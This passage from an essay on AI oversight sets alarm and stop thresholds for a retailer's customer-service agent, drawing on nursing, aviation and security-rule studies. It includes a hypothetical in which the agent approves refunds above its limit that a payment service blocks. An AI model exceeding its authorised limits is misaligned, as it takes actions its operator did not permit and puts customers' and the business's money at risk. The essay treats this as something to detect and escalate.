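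A slow response to an alarm can also reflect good judgement. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten newborns in a Dutch intensive care unit. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds of a critical alarm only 26% of the time. But the nurses saw each alarm on a handheld device, and they were more likely to come for a slow heartbeat, a long alarm or an unstable infant. Most alarms lasted seconds. In a study of 38 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, HealthDay reports, nurses took at least 10.4 minutes to respond to half of all alarms, but answered the 50 most important ones in about a minute.

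The nurses could do this because each alarm came with information about its type and the patient. An alarm for an AI system should likewise include the product, the size of the change and some of the failed answers. Repeated alarms with the same cause should arrive as a single alarm.

Training nurses to manage alarms has had mixed results. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who received a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits and cancelled unnecessary alarms more often than a control group, and their response times improved. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* found no improvement in response times in two intensive care units after a similar effort. Reducing false alarms is probably more reliable than training.

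### When harmless failures start to seem normal

People learn to ignore a warning after repeated false alarms, but they can also learn to ignore a real fault if it hasn't hurt anyone yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and the first example was the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *Out of this world* recounts that engineers knew the O-rings, seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, were eroding, but accepted the erosion because it had done no immediate harm on earlier flights.

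Experiments and interviews suggest that people often come to tolerate risks. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital employee recalls a clinician who at first found the local process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose, but who said that staff accept it after a while.

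Suppose the retailer's agent sometimes approves a refund above its limit, and the payment service blocks it. If the block fails 5% of the time, ten such attempts in a row will do no harm about 60% of the time. The retailer can therefore learn little from ten harmless attempts about whether the block is reliable, but it does know that the agent ignores its limit. It should count every attempt as a failure when it estimates q, whether or not money left the account.

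It may help to list in advance the events that should trigger escalation after a single occurrence. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes a study of data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that were known to have caused accidents, but they were likely to miss the lessons of other near misses. A list of triggers creates recognised categories, but staff also need a way to report events that aren't on it.

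### Rules fixed in advance

An operator that sets its thresholds before an incident can do so without pressure from an angry customer or a sales target. This helps only if people follow the rules. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and go around if the plane is unstable (for instance, too fast) below a set height. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots go around in only about 3% of those. Pilots therefore break the rule on roughly 39 of every 1,000 approaches.

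*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that going around could have prevented 83% of the cases over 16 years in which planes ran off the runway. But pilots thought the rule's criteria were unrealistic, and managers seldom followed up when someone ignored them. Crews also said that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis concede that the industry's guidance may have encouraged go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. In terms of the formula, whoever set the threshold put C too low, and pilots used their own threshold instead.

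They recommend criteria that make sense to the people who use them, automatic alerts, a target for compliance, and a follow-up without punishment each time a crew lands from an unstable approach. These recommendations apply well to AI systems, but judgement still matters for failures that no rule covers. Just over half of the planes that ran off the runway had made a stable approach, so a rule against landing from an unstable one would not have applied to them.

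Fixed numbers also fit some tasks badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* criticises rules such as escalating after 20 steps, because they interrupt a task that needs 50 steps and let an agent stuck on a five-step task continue until step 20. It recommends updating the probability of success after each step and escalating when this falls too low. The operator still sets the threshold in advance, but as a probability instead of a number of steps.

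A reasonable compromise is to let staff stop a system on judgement alone but require written reasons from anyone who wants to keep it running past a threshold. The operator must also make sure that someone can act. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had coded, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Some of those incidents were probably over before anyone could have stopped them. Where a stop had been possible, the usual obstacle was a lack of clear authority for informational, economic and social harms, and a lack of technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

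### Reviews and drills

After an incident, the operator can check the formula by comparing the actual harm with L, the actual cost of the stop with C, and the share of alarms that were genuine with q. But one incident is a small sample. A team that tightens a threshold after every missed fault and loosens it after every false alarm repeats the mistake shown in Deming's funnel experiment, where adjusting a stable process after each result makes the results vary more.

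In practice, teams mostly loosen their alert rules rather than tighten them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule gives too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against a particular technique, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the most important exclusions first. An attacker could exploit 64% of the exclusions based on file paths just by choosing the right filename.

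Each exclusion may have been sensible when someone added it, but nobody was responsible for removing it later. An operator can give every exclusion and loosened threshold an owner and an expiry date. The old setting then returns on that date unless someone renews the change.

A working stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

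Drills might help, but the evidence is indirect. Blajev and Curtis found that go-arounds (aborted landings) are rare, that training doesn't adequately cover many of their difficulties, and that pilots with more experience in an aircraft type perform them better. An engineer who has never withdrawn an AI agent may be in a similar position. A drill also measures how long a stop takes and how it affects customers, which the operator would otherwise have to guess. If withdrawing the agent takes 40 minutes instead of the planned five, a stop avoids less harm than the retailer assumed.

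### A sample rule set

The retailer could start with the rules below. They assume the earlier figures: 10,000 answers a day, a normal error rate of 0.3%, a limit of 0.5%, a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and flags 5% of good ones, and staff who check 100 random answers a day.

| Trigger | First step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One customer sees another's personal data | Disable order lookup within 5 minutes | Judgement about harm; the stopping rule gives a threshold near 0.5% |
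| One attempted refund above the agent's limit, even if blocked | Staff approve all refunds | Judgement, supported by research on near misses |
| One answer that calls a recalled product safe | Withdraw the agent | Judgement about harm |
| The live prompt or model differs from the approved version | Roll back, or call an engineer if the provider made the change | Documented failures, such as Grok's |
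| At least 3 wrong answers in 20 replays of a reported question | Send that topic to staff | Calculation: catches 96% of questions that fail 30% of the time |
| The judge flags more than 5.9% of a day's answers | An engineer investigates the same day | Calculation: three standard deviations above the normal 5.2% |
| At least 16 wrong answers among 3,000 random checks in a month | Narrow the assistant's job until a redesign works | Judgement for the 0.5% limit; calculation for the count |
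| Failed requests use 2% of the monthly error budget in an hour | Call an engineer at once | Google's recommended starting point |

The first four rows are one-event triggers and the rest are rate triggers. As before, the on-call engineer takes the first step, except that the incident lead withdraws the agent. Only a senior manager may overrule a trigger, and they must write down the values of q, L and C that would justify it. The team reviews all thresholds every three months, exclusions expire after 90 days, and each engineer practises disabling order lookup twice a year. These intervals are judgement calls, since none of the studies above tested them.

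If the assistant stays at its normal error rate, the two rules based on the judge and the monthly checks will together give less than one false alarm a year. The monthly rule has about a 97% chance of catching an error rate of 0.8%. The daily rule is for larger jumps, because the flagged share reaches 5.9% only when about 1.4% of answers are wrong. These figures assume failures are independent and the judge's error rates stay the same. The retailer should therefore calculate its normal level from at least a month of real flagged shares and recalculate the limit whenever the judge changes.

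The one-event triggers depend most on judgement. The retailer can test them by searching old logs for each kind of event, since it can't wait for a leak. If one turns up every few weeks and investigation shows it to be harmless, the retailer has defined it too broadly, but if the breaches are real, the system already needs repair.
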